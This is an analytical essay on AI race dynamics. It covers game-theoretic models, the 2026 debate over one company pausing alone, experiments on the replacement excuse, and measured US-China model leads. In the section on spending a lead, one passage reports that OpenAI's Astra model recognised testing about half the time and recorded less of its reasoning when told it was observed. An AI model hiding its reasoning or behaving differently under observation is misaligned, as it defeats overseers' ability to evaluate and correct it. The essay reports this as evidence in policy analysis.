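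*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until one stops for good. The danger comes from advancing the technology, not from using it. After one firm stops, the other continues until the proportional gain in profit from going further no longer exceeds the risk of disaster.

How far the remaining firm goes depends on how the firms' profits are related. If a firm's profit is one number for its own technology multiplied by another for its rival's, the rival's number doesn't affect the proportional gain from further progress. The remaining firm then goes exactly as far and as fast as it would have if its rival had stayed, so "someone else will build it" is true in this case. But if the rival's progress subtracts from a firm's profit, a firm whose rival stopped early already earns more, so further progress adds proportionally less and the firm stops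 sooner. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's progress never weakens a firm's incentive to go further, which rules out cases where a rival's exit would strengthen the remaining firm's incentive.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models several companies competing for a commercial prize. Arriving early improves a company's odds of winning, and all the companies' research adds to a danger they share. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three equal companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The 75% is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, which Gan treats as a scenario. A rule binding all three companies would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%.

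With two companies instead of three, the period takes about 28 months and the risk is 53%. Gan assumes a given common pace is equally dangerous however many companies there are, so all of this improvement comes from the two remaining companies racing less hard. In this comparison they don't take over the departed company's chips, and the benefit could be smaller if they did.

If a company slows down instead of leaving, its rivals become more likely to win and so have more to lose in a catastrophe, which gives them a reason to slow down too. But while their odds are still low, a month's head start raises those odds by more than it did before, which gives them a reason to speed up. If one of N equal companies slows down slightly, the others slow down too if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each company would keep without it. This is always true with two companies. The prize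 must be worth more than three times what each would keep if there are three companies, and more than fifteen times if there are five.

Gan's main example has three companies and a prize multiple of exactly three, so rivals don't respond when one company slows down slightly. If it slows down a lot, they slow down partway, but this achieves much less than the same limit applied to all three. Restraint is therefore least likely to spread by itself in crowded industries.

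### When more than one system is dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues count only the danger from the winning team's AI. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan tested how much such an assumption matters for a leading country whose rival is six months behind and never slows down. In one version, the first country to finish the period ends the danger from the other, for example by intervening. In the other, the rival's programme continues and stays dangerous until it is complete.

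| What the leading country does | Catastrophe risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Catastrophe risk if the rival's programme runs to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves the compute to safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves the compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Keeps research low throughout and spends more on safety | 41% | 86% |
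| Slows only when the monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |

The same pause with safety research removes 51 percentage points of risk in one version and 5 in the other. The single-winner assumption made a careful leader's departure look harmful in the earlier three-developer example, but here it makes a pause look very good because the leader resumes and still finishes first. A pause short enough to preserve the lead can have the opposite effect from a permanent exit, yet people often use arguments against one to oppose the other.

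The ceiling raises the risk from 80% to 97% in the first version, although it makes the leader's own programme safer. It slows the leader late, when systems are most capable, and the rival then catches up with systems that are just as capable but less safe. A low research share spreads the delay over the whole period. All these figures rest on assumed inputs, and the rival in Gan's model follows a fixed plan whatever the leader does, so the direction of the changes is more useful than their size.

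### When rivals change and learn

Armstrong and colleagues also fix each team's capability, so no rival gains a departing leader's staff or customers. If all the rivals gained equally from them, the gaps and the risk would stay the same. But suppose that, in the first set of teams, the runner-up gained 0.2 more capability than the third team. Its lead would grow from 0.1 to 0.3, and the risk would be 70%, as it was before the leader left. If the third team instead gained 0.1 more than the runner-up, the two would be level and the risk would be 100%. The risk therefore depends on which rivals get the departing company's resources and how much each gets.

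The model has no calendar either, so an exit can't buy time. Gan's model of two countries shows how much time it could buy when the follower learns from the leader. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing what the leader has found. The second source dries up as the gap closes, so catching up with a leader that has stopped takes longer than the original lag. If u is the ratio of absorbed progress to the follower's own progress at the moment the leader stops, then, when its own research runs at a steady speed,

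catch-up time ÷ lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u.

A follower that gets about four fifths of its progress from the leader has a u of about 4 and needs roughly twice its lag to catch up, or 12 months if it is six months behind. With the same lag, a follower that keeps pace entirely through its own research would need six months, and one with as much compute as the leader would need about 4.4. Gan's four-fifths figure follows from the AI Futures Project's guess that catching up would take about a year, not from measurement, so measurements of real leads and of copying matter a great deal. Halving the rate at which the follower learns would extend its catch-up time to about 15 months, which is one reason to act against distillation before pausing.

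Rivals can also lose their reason to race when they learn from each other's research. If every company published its findings on capabilities immediately, nobody could get ahead, and in Gan's model of competing companies they would slow to the pace a common rule would set. In practice, companies keep some research private and release the rest late, which restores part of the incentive to race. Open publication would also help foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

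## The 2026 dispute over one company stopping alone

Race models make opposite predictions about whether rivals slow down when one company does. Several writers argued over the same question in late 2026. Most of them wanted a worldwide pause in AI development, but they disagreed about what a safety-minded company should do while nobody else has agreed to stop.

### Earlier arguments about pausing

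In her 2022 essay on slowing down AI, Katja Grace argued against the assumption that others will always build what one developer doesn't. *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) raised a different objection to pausing, that alignment research would stall because researchers would lack the evidence to tell which plausible theories are wrong. This objection is weaker now. Researchers could go on studying a company's existing models after it stops training new ones, as 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) pointed out. They can also learn much more from those models than they could from the models of 2023.

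*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed a scheme for developers to stop together. A developer whose model fails tests for dangerous capabilities would pause the related work, and other developers would pause theirs once they were told. They would study the capability, put precautions in place and resume only once certain conditions were met. Developers would not have to guess whether a rival intends to stop, because a failed test would start the pause.

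*Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes fun of people who mix up different kinds of pause. A supporter proposes that America and China both stop training new models, and the opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead while America paused.

In June 2026, after Anthropic said that pausing alone would accomplish much less than a joint pause, *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* called this reasoning "fundamentally wrong", saying it ignored many possible effects of pausing alone.

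### Alexander's case against stopping alone

Alexander named the dispute in *Against SURA* (2026). SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Zvi Mowshowitz quoted Alexander's definition in a long reply on 2 November. Alexander attributed three demands to SURA's supporters:

- Companies that take the alignment problem seriously have a moral duty to stop, whether or not they expect the race to continue without them.
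- Employees who take it seriously should resign, including those who work on alignment and those who think their company behaves better than its competitors.
- Countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect others, such as China, to keep racing.

He added that these people have no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway.

Alexander's first choice is a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A. Plan C covers everything else. Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) summarises how Plan C is meant to work. Under the plan, careful companies race now and widen their lead over careless ones. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause together and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before the others catch up.

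Alexander thinks that Plan A probably won't happen and that Plan C therefore accounts for a large share of the futures in which humanity survives. A call to stop persuades mainly people who already worry about alignment. If they act on it, the careful companies lose their lead and some of their most careful staff, and careless companies run the last stage of the race. Alexander therefore wants people to work for Plan A while preparing for Plan C. He thinks SURA sacrifices Plan C to try to improve the chances of Plan A, and that it is bad even for Plan A.

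Alexander thought SURA made sense only for people who held some combination of four beliefs: that alignment is very likely to fail, at least under Plan C; that racing is wrong regardless of its results; that racing uses up valuable time; and that resignations help the campaign for a pause. Mowshowitz replied that the case for SURA could hold even if all four were false. He agreed that racing uses up time and that resignations help, but wanted to discuss how much.

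He said Alexander's strongest point was that Plan A is unlikely and much of the hope lies in Plan C. He also agreed that Plan C would suffer if every careful company and employee stopped. But he denied that each departure does harm. Raising awareness helps both plans, so he expected a reasonable amount of stopping and resigning to help Plan A and perhaps Plan C.

This reply works better for employees than for companies. One researcher's resignation changes a company little, but there are only a few frontier developers, and fewer that Alexander would call careful. If Anthropic stopped, much of Plan C might be lost.

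### Pausing first and resuming if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and as chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, replied to Alexander on 3 November. Irving said that Alexander was attacking a strawman and had admitted as much deep in his post. SURA as Alexander defined it has no second step, but Irving's plan does.

Under his plan, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic announces that it has stopped its capability research. It can stop only its frontier training runs, or stop small-scale capability research as well. The choice matters because small-scale research can find better methods for the next large run.

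The company defines the pause in its own terms. Irving thinks this is much easier than agreeing on one definition with everyone else, because the company can describe the pause using its existing teams and projects and disrupt its other work less. The company also says it wants to work with other companies and countries to strengthen the definition over time and make it fit what they do. But a definition based on one company's internal structure is hard for outsiders to check.

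Capabilities staff move to alignment and products, so the company keeps people whom rivals might otherwise hire and can keep earning money. How it divides them between the two could matter a great deal. In one version of Gan's model of two countries, a year's pause removes far more risk when the leader moves its computing power to safety research than to serving customers. If nobody follows the company's example, it resumes training.

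Irving also disputed that companies are more willing to promise to pause if others do than to pause first. A conditional promise commits a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, interpreted with the help of game theory, and Irving said companies don't tend to act on such evidence. If Anthropic had promised to stop once OpenAI and Google slowed down, and OpenAI then postponed a training run, Anthropic would have to judge whether OpenAI was slowing down for safety, fixing a technical fault or hiding a different run. It would have to decide this when stopping was expensive and continuing was easy to justify.

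The same difficulty comes up at the end of Irving's own plan, when the company has to decide whether anyone has followed. But when the evidence is unclear, a company that promised a conditional pause keeps racing, whereas one that has already paused stays paused until it decides that the trial has failed. Its investors would probably press it to decide quickly.

OpenAI does have a written rule that depends on what its rivals do. In 2025, it reserved the right to loosen its precautions when a rival releases a high-risk model without them, as 80,000 Hours reported. That rule is easy to apply because a release is public and OpenAI gains by responding to it. A promise to stop lacks both advantages, which supports Irving's point.

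Irving told Tom Reed that fewer than ten people, including the heads of the companies and the leaders of a few countries, might be enough to slow AI down if they agreed. But he said none of the chief executives wanted to hear this argument, because they "only want to do the non-unilateral things".

A company that pauses alone would probably lose less ground by doing it early. 80,000 Hours estimated that if OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would get about a month further ahead. If a competitor's AI could do all the work of AI research, with thousands of copies running day and night, it might do several months' worth of research during that pause. The competitor would also be getting faster, so OpenAI would be less likely to recover its position when it resumed.

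### Spending a lead on safety

Plan C also includes a pause, but at the end of the race. Its success depends on how long the careful companies' lead is and what they can do with it.

In an exchange that Mowshowitz quoted, Alexander told Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, that a really good version of Plan C had a better than 90% chance of working. Alexander puts the overall chance of disaster at 25%. He expected a good Plan C to go much better than the real world probably will, so he took a little less than half of that figure. His estimate therefore rests on his general view of the danger rather than on evidence about how long alignment research takes.

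Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. He also objected that Alexander and his friends would be betting everything on their own judgement. He didn't say how long the work would take, so neither man has shown whether a year is enough. Habryka thought governments should be willing to risk war to stop a foreign laboratory from building superintelligence. Alexander replied that this would matter only in the small fraction of cases where the American government took alignment very seriously and the Chinese government didn't.

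Mowshowitz was less sure than either of them. He could imagine temporary fixes keeping AI systems under control until the systems could do the alignment research themselves, but he gave several reasons why the risk could still be 90% or more. The strategy might not work even if companies carried it out well, and from what he had seen of the companies, he expected them to carry it out badly. He also thought current plans for what to do with aligned AI could end in disaster.

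The lead may also be shorter than Habryka and Alexander assumed. CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz quoted a warning from Christiano, an alignment researcher, that if a company built very powerful AI and then delayed releasing it for safety reasons, there was a good chance that the system or the techniques behind it would leak or be stolen. The company would then lose its lead during the pause that Plan C depends on.

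Christiano wants developers to pause progress on frontier algorithms now, until security and alignment are good enough to continue. He puts the chance of disaster at 50% if they continue as fast as they can. Like Plan C, his proposal aims to make time for safety work, but the pause would come before the dangerous system exists.

The companies would also need to know when their system was safe. 80,000 Hours reported that OpenAI's Astra model could tell around half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The outside testers said they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A company with a month left and a rival close behind would face the same uncertainty with more at stake. Early pauses depend on these tests too, but leave more time to improve them.

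### How much influence a pause would need

An invented calculation can show why people with the same first choice disagree about stopping alone. Suppose that a worldwide pause has a 10% chance of happening if no company stops alone, and that a 5% risk of catastrophe would remain even with the pause. If one careful company stops, a worldwide pause becomes more likely. But if it never comes, the race that follows is more dangerous because the careful company has fallen behind. Stopping alone reduces the total risk only if it raises the chance of a worldwide pause by more than

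0.9 × (race risk if the company stops − race risk if it continues) ÷ (race risk if the company stops − 5%).

| Race risk if the company continues | Race risk if the company stops | Increase needed in the chance of a worldwide pause |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 68 percentage points |
| 10% | 12% | 26 percentage points |
| 25% | 27% | 8 percentage points |
| 80% | 82% | 2 percentage points |

The first row roughly follows Alexander's view. In that row, Plan C works well and stopping ruins it, so for stopping to be worthwhile, one company's example would have to make a worldwide pause much more likely. The second row fits a pause like Irving's, in which the company loses only a little ground before it returns. In the other two rows, the damage stays at two points but the race itself is more dangerous.

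In the last row, even a small influence on other companies and governments justifies stopping. People who think hurried alignment work is nearly hopeless can therefore support stopping alone without expecting many others to follow. People who trust Plan C need much stronger evidence that others would follow.

### Does it matter who is racing?

Buterin objected to Plan C on other grounds. He compared it with an openly jingoistic post by an American technology entrepreneur. He thought Alexander's plan sounded much wiser but amounted to the same thing in practice. He saw the same reasoning in both, that AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we must speed up to stay ahead of the bad guys.

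Buterin based his argument on ideas from Alexander's essays of the 2010s. In one of them, Alexander called logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right, while violence and rhetoric work equally well for both sides. Buterin thinks Plan C is the opposite of an asymmetric weapon, because speed and secrecy help a careless company as much as a careful one, and each can sincerely believe that it ought to win.

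Even if a company is more careful than its rivals, they have no easy way to know that. If Anthropic speeds up so that it can pause later, a Chinese company just sees a competitor speeding up. If the Chinese company then speeds up too, Plan C shortens the lead it depends on. Buterin also has some sympathy for Chinese and other laboratories that release their models openly, and doesn't accept that they are the bad guys. He said he had only medium confidence in all of this.

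*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that he was in favour of bargaining. If governments won't agree, his second choice is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepted that they might fail to arrange one. But he didn't think the better side should give up if no deal was reached. He hates war, but would not ask Ukraine to surrender or its arms makers to stop supplying it. Nor would he ask one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

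Pace thought these comparisons left out the danger that the better side creates. He imagined drug cartels planning to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens planning to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. He asked whether the government, if it stopped the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In another example, a company that works on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because a rival is building one, on the grounds that its own staff are more upstanding and slightly better at safety.

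In one respect, Pace's comparisons fit AI better than Ukraine's defence does, because a careful developer's model might kill everyone and Ukraine's defence doesn't risk that. But in the Mexican example somebody has already stopped the cartels, while Alexander is asking what to do when nobody can stop the other side. In that situation the second group might be the only obstacle to the cartels. Pace's doomsday example does include a rival that is still building, and the choice there depends on how much safer the second company is and whether its device would protect anyone from the first.

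### Which comes first, the pause or the deal?

On 1 December 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a different order, pausing first, then negotiating, and resuming development only if negotiations fail. Its position is close to Irving's, but Eli Lifland, writing for the project, was discussing an American pause, not one by a single company. The United States can negotiate with China, restrict chip sales and make its own companies stop together, none of which Anthropic can do.

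The two plans also end differently. Irving's company would resume training if its example didn't work. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, training would resume if talks failed, and somebody would have to decide when they had failed. Talks can drag on, and a country that wanted to catch up would have a reason to prolong them. But the prospect of America resuming training also gives China a reason to reach a deal, at least if it fears losing the race. How far China could get during the pause depends on how much it relies on American work.

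Alexander and Anthropic both want an agreement to come first. Under Anthropic's June offer, others would have to stop verifiably before Anthropic did. If everybody near the frontier made the same offer and nobody went first, they could all keep building even though they wanted to stop. Somebody still has to write the terms and persuade the others to sign. Staff at the companies have also called for coordination. Axios quoted Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed the summer petition, as saying "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

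Mowshowitz reported that Amodei called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might reach powerful AI first. Mowshowitz took him to mean a pause by America or Anthropic that China didn't join. Amodei's other reasons were the good that AI could do and his belief that companies can build it safely. Alexander had asked Amodei to say plainly whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if all the relevant parties joined. Mowshowitz presumed that Amodei would still oppose one and thought he should say so.

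Amodei has also promised to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely. That would be a unilateral pause too, triggered by Anthropic's judgement of its own systems rather than by what its rivals did. Anthropic would stop only after it had found a danger it couldn't manage, and Mowshowitz could find no explanation of why Amodei expected to notice in time.

Some opponents of a pause worry that humanity might never start again. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks that risk is low. She compared the worry to that of a person on fire who doesn't want the flames put out because he might never get warm again. But she was writing about AI development as a whole. A single company that stops can restart its training whenever it likes, but it may not regain its place in the race.

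### The factual premises in dispute

Some of the disagreement is moral. Mowshowitz, for instance, considers it wrong in itself to build something that might kill everyone, and rejects the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. But the two sides also make different assumptions about matters of fact:

1. **The chance of a worldwide pause.** Alexander thinks that one probably won't happen. Irving thinks that fewer than ten people might be able to slow AI down.
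2. **The effect of one company's example.** Alexander thinks that calls to stop alone make even a worldwide pause less likely. Mowshowitz expects reasonable versions to make it more likely.
3. **The difficulty of alignment.** Alexander gives a really good Plan C a better than 90% chance. Habryka doesn't believe that one side could solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months.
4. **The length of the lead.** Plan C needs a lead long enough for serious research. CA23 expects Anthropic's to be less than a month.
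5. **Security.** Plan C assumes that a company can hold back a powerful system while it works on safety. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that the system or its methods would leak or be stolen.
6. **The effect of finishing first.** CA23 thinks that Anthropic means to use its most advanced AI for a "pivotal act", a single step that would greatly change who is in danger from AI. If rivals' systems remain dangerous afterwards, a lead is worth much less.
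7. **The difference between companies.** Alexander thinks that some companies take alignment much more seriously than others. Even CA23, a critic of Anthropic's strategy, grants that its models are less misaligned than OpenAI's and that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. Mowshowitz expects the companies to carry out even a good plan badly.
8. **The cost of returning.** Irving's plan assumes that a company can pause, see whether others follow and then resume. 80,000 Hours expects the cost of a pause to rise steeply once AI does the research.
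9. **China's response.** Amodei fears that authoritarian states would use a pause to get ahead. Mowshowitz thinks that America's lead is large enough to make the risk manageable.
10. **The time left.** Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, now has a baseline scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself in 2027, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI #194*. Mowshowitz agreed that the danger in 2027 was real, but thought that many people had changed their forecasts too much.

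## Laboratory experiments on the replacement excuse

Several of the disputed premises concern how people act when they expect others to go ahead. Economists have run experiments to test whether ordinary people do more harm when they think someone else would do it anyway. They call that justification the replacement excuse, or the replacement logic. The experiments can't show whether the excuse is morally sound.

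### Eight people and eight mice

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered 252 people, mostly students, €10 each to agree to the killing of mice. The subjects watched a video of mice dying in gas and learned that a spared mouse would live for about two years. The mice were left over from animal research, and laboratories normally kill such mice, so the experiment saved some. The subjects found this out only afterwards.

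Of the 124 subjects who each decided alone whether one mouse would be killed, 46.0% took the money. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Each member who agreed to the killing got €10, and the mice survived only if all eight members refused. Of these subjects, 58.6% took the money. Every group had at least one member who did, so all of the groups' mice died. The difference between the two percentages is statistically significant, but only narrowly (p = 0.04).

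Economists call a person pivotal if their choice decides the outcome. Subjects in the groups also estimated the chance that all seven others had refused, which is the chance that they were pivotal themselves. A quarter of them put it at 3.5% or less, and another quarter put it above 35%. The lower the estimate, the more likely the subject was to have taken the money. That is how people who care only about outcomes should behave. They should take the money whenever

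€10 ≥ chance that the other seven all refuse × what the eight deaths are worth to the subject in euros.

Someone who would pay €100 to save the mice should refuse the money if the chance of being pivotal is 20% and take it if the chance is 5%. But 17.9% of subjects who were certain that they were not pivotal still refused.

Falk and colleagues repeated the experiment with a charity for children with cancer. Subjects either kept €10 or let €15 go to the charity. Of the 121 subjects who decided alone, 39.7% kept the money. Of the 120 who decided in groups of eight, where a donation of €120 went ahead only if nobody kept the money, 58.3% kept it. None of the fifteen groups donated. The subjects then played an unexpected second round. Those who decided alone behaved almost exactly as before, but the share of group members who kept the money rose by 12.5 percentage points.

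Subjects underestimated their powerlessness, although exaggerating it would have helped excuse them. Given how many people kept the money, the chance that seven others would all refuse was about 0.2%, and nearly everyone thought it was higher. A group of 87 spectators, who had no choice of their own to justify and could earn €2 for an accurate estimate, made much the same mistake on average. The excuse was therefore truer than most subjects realised, and better-informed subjects would probably have done more harm.

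### Going first

In another version of the charity experiment, the members of 30 eight-person groups chose one after another, and each could see the earlier choices. Once somebody had kept the money and destroyed the donation, 145 of the 153 later members kept theirs too. While the donation was still intact, only about a third kept the money. The restraint of earlier members may have encouraged the later ones, but later members also had fewer people after them who could destroy the donation.

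Thirteen of the 30 people who went first kept the money, about the same proportion as among people who decided alone. The other seventeen gave it up, but the donation survived in only two of their groups. In the second round, 23 of the 30 first movers kept the money. People who had tried to set an example, or had seen one fail, mostly stopped trying to set one.

This version comes closest to Irving's proposal that a company should pause first and see whether anyone follows. The result is discouraging for him, but the experiment's rules were probably harsher than the AI industry's, because one selfish member out of eight could destroy the whole donation. If the risks from several developers add up, a pause that half of them join still removes some danger, so a first mover has less reason to feel that the effort was wasted.

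### Whether a clear norm helps

Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, put subjects in situations where another subject could take a selfish gain if they turned it down, so refusing might not prevent the selfish act. Their 2017 working paper reported that subjects didn't use this as an excuse when a social norm, a shared view of how people ought to behave, classed the act as immoral. Without such a norm, subjects were more inclined to act selfishly when someone else could do so in their place. In the talk *Social Norms and the Replacement Logic*, Bartling (2015) said that people seemed to focus on their own conduct when there was a clear norm and on the outcome when there wasn't.

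The published version is more cautious, describing the data as "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse. If the result holds, the excuse should work well in the AI industry, because there is no clear norm against training frontier models. Senior officials and chief executives defend it in public, while some of their own staff sign petitions to slow it down. The result also suggests that campaigns against AI development could have an effect even if no company stops at first, by making the work less respectable.

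But Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024), in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, found that people used the excuse despite a norm. In their markets of five buyers and five sellers, each unit traded cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF, enough for four doses of measles vaccine. The buyer and seller shared less profit on each further unit, down to only 20 cents.

In one kind of market, each trader could trade only one unit, and in a second, only three, so a trader who held back reduced the total that the market could trade. In a third, unrestricted kind, any trader could serve the whole market, so others could trade whatever one trader left untraded. There, 83% of traders tried to trade units that brought them tiny gains at a comparatively large cost to the charity. The share was 16% with the one-unit limit and 32% with the three-unit limit. Total trade in the unrestricted market was about what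 economists would expect from people who didn't care about the vaccines.

When Ziegler and colleagues asked about taking €1 instead of donating €1.50 to UNICEF, 841 of 1,022 participants called it socially inappropriate. Traders' disapproval of trading was about the same in all three kinds of market. The excuse made traders less likely to act on their view of what was right, but it didn't change that view.

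The two studies' results may differ because a norm that holds when somebody makes a single choice can weaken in a market, where people watch others trade round after round. Participants found cancelling donations a little less objectionable in markets than when deciding alone. If so, a norm against dangerous AI development would have to hold while developers watched competitors go ahead for years.

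### Other explanations

A few unscrupulous traders could have done most of the damage in the unrestricted markets. To test this, Ziegler and colleagues formed markets made up only of people who cared moderately about the donations, and told the participants this. These markets did just as much harm as the unrestricted ones.

Repetition is another possible cause. In 2013, Falk and Szech reported that people were more willing to kill mice in a market than when they decided alone. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir reproduced the main result but concluded that repeated play, not the market, had worn down people's morals. This criticism doesn't apply to the later mouse experiment, in which everyone decided only once. It also can't explain the difference between restricted and unrestricted markets, because traders in every market played the same number of rounds.

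Most of the evidence comes from students, but *Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025) surveyed 2,369 people chosen to represent the German population. Participants chose between a cheap product and one that caused lower carbon emissions. When the choice was between a flight and a train, some also read that if they didn't take the flight, "someone else might take it instead". This sentence raised the share choosing the flight by 5.5 percentage points. A similar sentence raised the share choosing an ordinary cotton shirt over an organic one by 5.4 points, though that result is statistically weaker, and another had no clear effect on choices between apples. These results are preliminary and the effects are small.

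The excuse influenced people even though it didn't apply to their real choice. Danzer and Holzmann picked a fifth of the participants at random and carried out one choice for each. Choosing the flight paid €25 in cash, and choosing the train paid a climate charity for a cut in emissions that nobody else could undo. They also told another group that a seat might stay empty if they didn't fly, which raised the share choosing the flight by 12.1 percentage points. Many people may welcome any reason to think that a harm will happen anyway, whether or not someone else would take their place.

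### How the excuse creates replacements

In the mouse experiment, the people subjects expected to replace them were other subjects reasoning the same way. Each person who took the money because others probably would made it more likely that others were right to expect someone to take it. Ziegler and colleagues described the same "self-fulfilling cycle" among traders. The table applies the rule for outcome-minded subjects to a group of eight.

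| Share of people expected to refuse | Chance that all seven others refuse | Refusing is worthwhile only if the deaths matter more than |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | €14 |
| 90% | 48% | €21 |
| 80% | 21% | €48 |
| 70% | 8% | €121 |
| 50% | 0.8% | €1,280 |

Someone who values the mice at €71, roughly the average Falk and colleagues estimated, refuses the money if they expect 80% of people to refuse, but takes it if they expect only 70% to. That lowers the share who refuse, and someone who cares more about the mice then takes the money too. Falk and colleagues calculated that in groups of eight this would continue until practically everyone who cares about outcomes took the money.

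For groups of three, Falk and colleagues found three equilibria, meaning situations in which everyone's expectations of the others are correct. The share of people who agree to the killing is 14% in one, 66% in another, and 86% in the third. People with the same values could therefore behave well or badly depending on what they expected of one another. There are only a few frontier developers, so a pessimistic forecast could do a lot to make itself come true.

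Ziegler and colleagues tested the effect of forecasts directly. Just before certain units were traded, they showed some traders figures from an earlier session in which many people had been trading at that point, and showed others figures from a session in which few had been. Traders shown the higher figures traded more. Romagnoli, presenting the study in a seminar, added that traders came to believe that others were less moral than they really were. A developer that watches its rivals build could make the same mistake and conclude that they don't care about safety, when in fact its rivals are building because they expect it to build.

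The number of replacements the excuse creates depends on how many people would do harm without it. Falk and colleagues estimated that only 8.9% of their subjects would have killed eight mice for €10 if the decision had been theirs alone. In that case, about 47% of groups would have contained nobody willing to do it, and most of the people who killed did so because of the excuse. But the estimate depends on an assumption about how much people's feelings for the mice vary, and it looks low beside the 46.0% who killed a single mouse. If 46% would have killed the eight mice without the excuse, fewer than one group in a hundred would have spared them, so the forecast that someone would kill them would have come true anyway.

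The same uncertainty applies to AI. Anthropic's offer of a conditional pause implies that its rivals' plans affect whether it builds. A company that would build regardless of what its rivals did would replace one that held back, and its decision wouldn't depend on any forecast about them. Bessent's claim that America can't pause because China won't could be true of China, but it also gives Chinese officials reason to expect that America won't pause.

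### From students to companies

The rules of the mouse and charity experiments guaranteed that any one person could do all the harm at once. AI companies have no such guarantee about their rivals, who need chips, staff and time and may take over only part of the work. The experiments show what people do when replacement is easy, but they don't measure how easy it is in AI.

The stakes for subjects were also tiny, and it's hard to say how larger ones would change people's choices. A company can earn billions by continuing, but its managers could die in the catastrophe they risk, whereas subjects lost only peace of mind when the mice died. People who take the danger seriously should therefore give great weight to even a small chance that their own choice decides the outcome.

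Subjects collected their money in sealed envelopes and could not talk to one another. A chief executive is known by name and has to justify decisions to staff, journalists and regulators. This might make the excuse harder to use, or give the executive more reason to prepare a good one. Companies, unlike the subjects, can negotiate with one another and ask governments to enforce an agreement. That could matter a lot, since Falk and colleagues estimate that each group gave up something worth about €71 to its average member for payments of €10.

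A student in an experiment decides only for themselves, while a company's decision passes through managers, a board and investors, who may each think that the others would go ahead without them. A manager who refuses can be replaced by someone who won't. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who hid losses at the energy company Enron, said that Enron would have found someone else if he had refused, though he didn't think this excused him. Falk and colleagues advise organisations to make members individually responsible for what they do, but they didn't test this on a board.

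These experiments also did not test the claim that a replacement would be worse, since the mice died in the same way whoever took the money. When Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, defended arms sales to Saudi Arabia in 2016, he said that other Western countries would gladly take Britain's place and care less about humanitarian law. Amodei and Bessent make similar claims about AI. People who believe a replacement would be worse can see continuing as a duty, so they may be even more willing to continue than the subjects who took €10.

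## How quickly others catch up: measured leads between companies and countries

Unlike the subjects in the mouse and charity experiments, AI developers can't immediately take one another's place. How long they would need depends on how far ahead the leader is and how much of their progress comes from copying the leader. Recent estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models range from almost nothing to about nine months, partly because they measure different things.

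### Turning test scores into months

Most estimates of a lead start from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 on it in August 2025, and the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. Researchers usually measure a lag by finding when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. On Epoch's index, Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, though the gap has varied between four and 14 months.

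The pseudonymous blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, called this a backward-looking gap. A forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The claim that someone else will build it is about the forward-looking gap. Benchmarks can't measure that gap, because it depends on how fast the follower moves once the leader has stopped.

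A lag in months can look small even when the leader is far ahead. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models in June 2026 on an index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached only 3.4 months earlier, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. A small percentage lead can also be misleading. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reported that the US-China gap had "effectively closed" because Anthropic's top model led by only 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. On Epoch's scale, a lead of 8 points is only about 5% of the leader's score, yet it takes more than six months to gain at the usual rate.

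Release timing also distorts these measures, because research is continuous but companies publish models only every few weeks or months. If 15 points on Epoch's scale count as a year of progress, OpenAI was 5.7 months behind the trend in September 2024 and 1.6 months ahead of it in December. Most of that swing probably reflects when OpenAI released its models.

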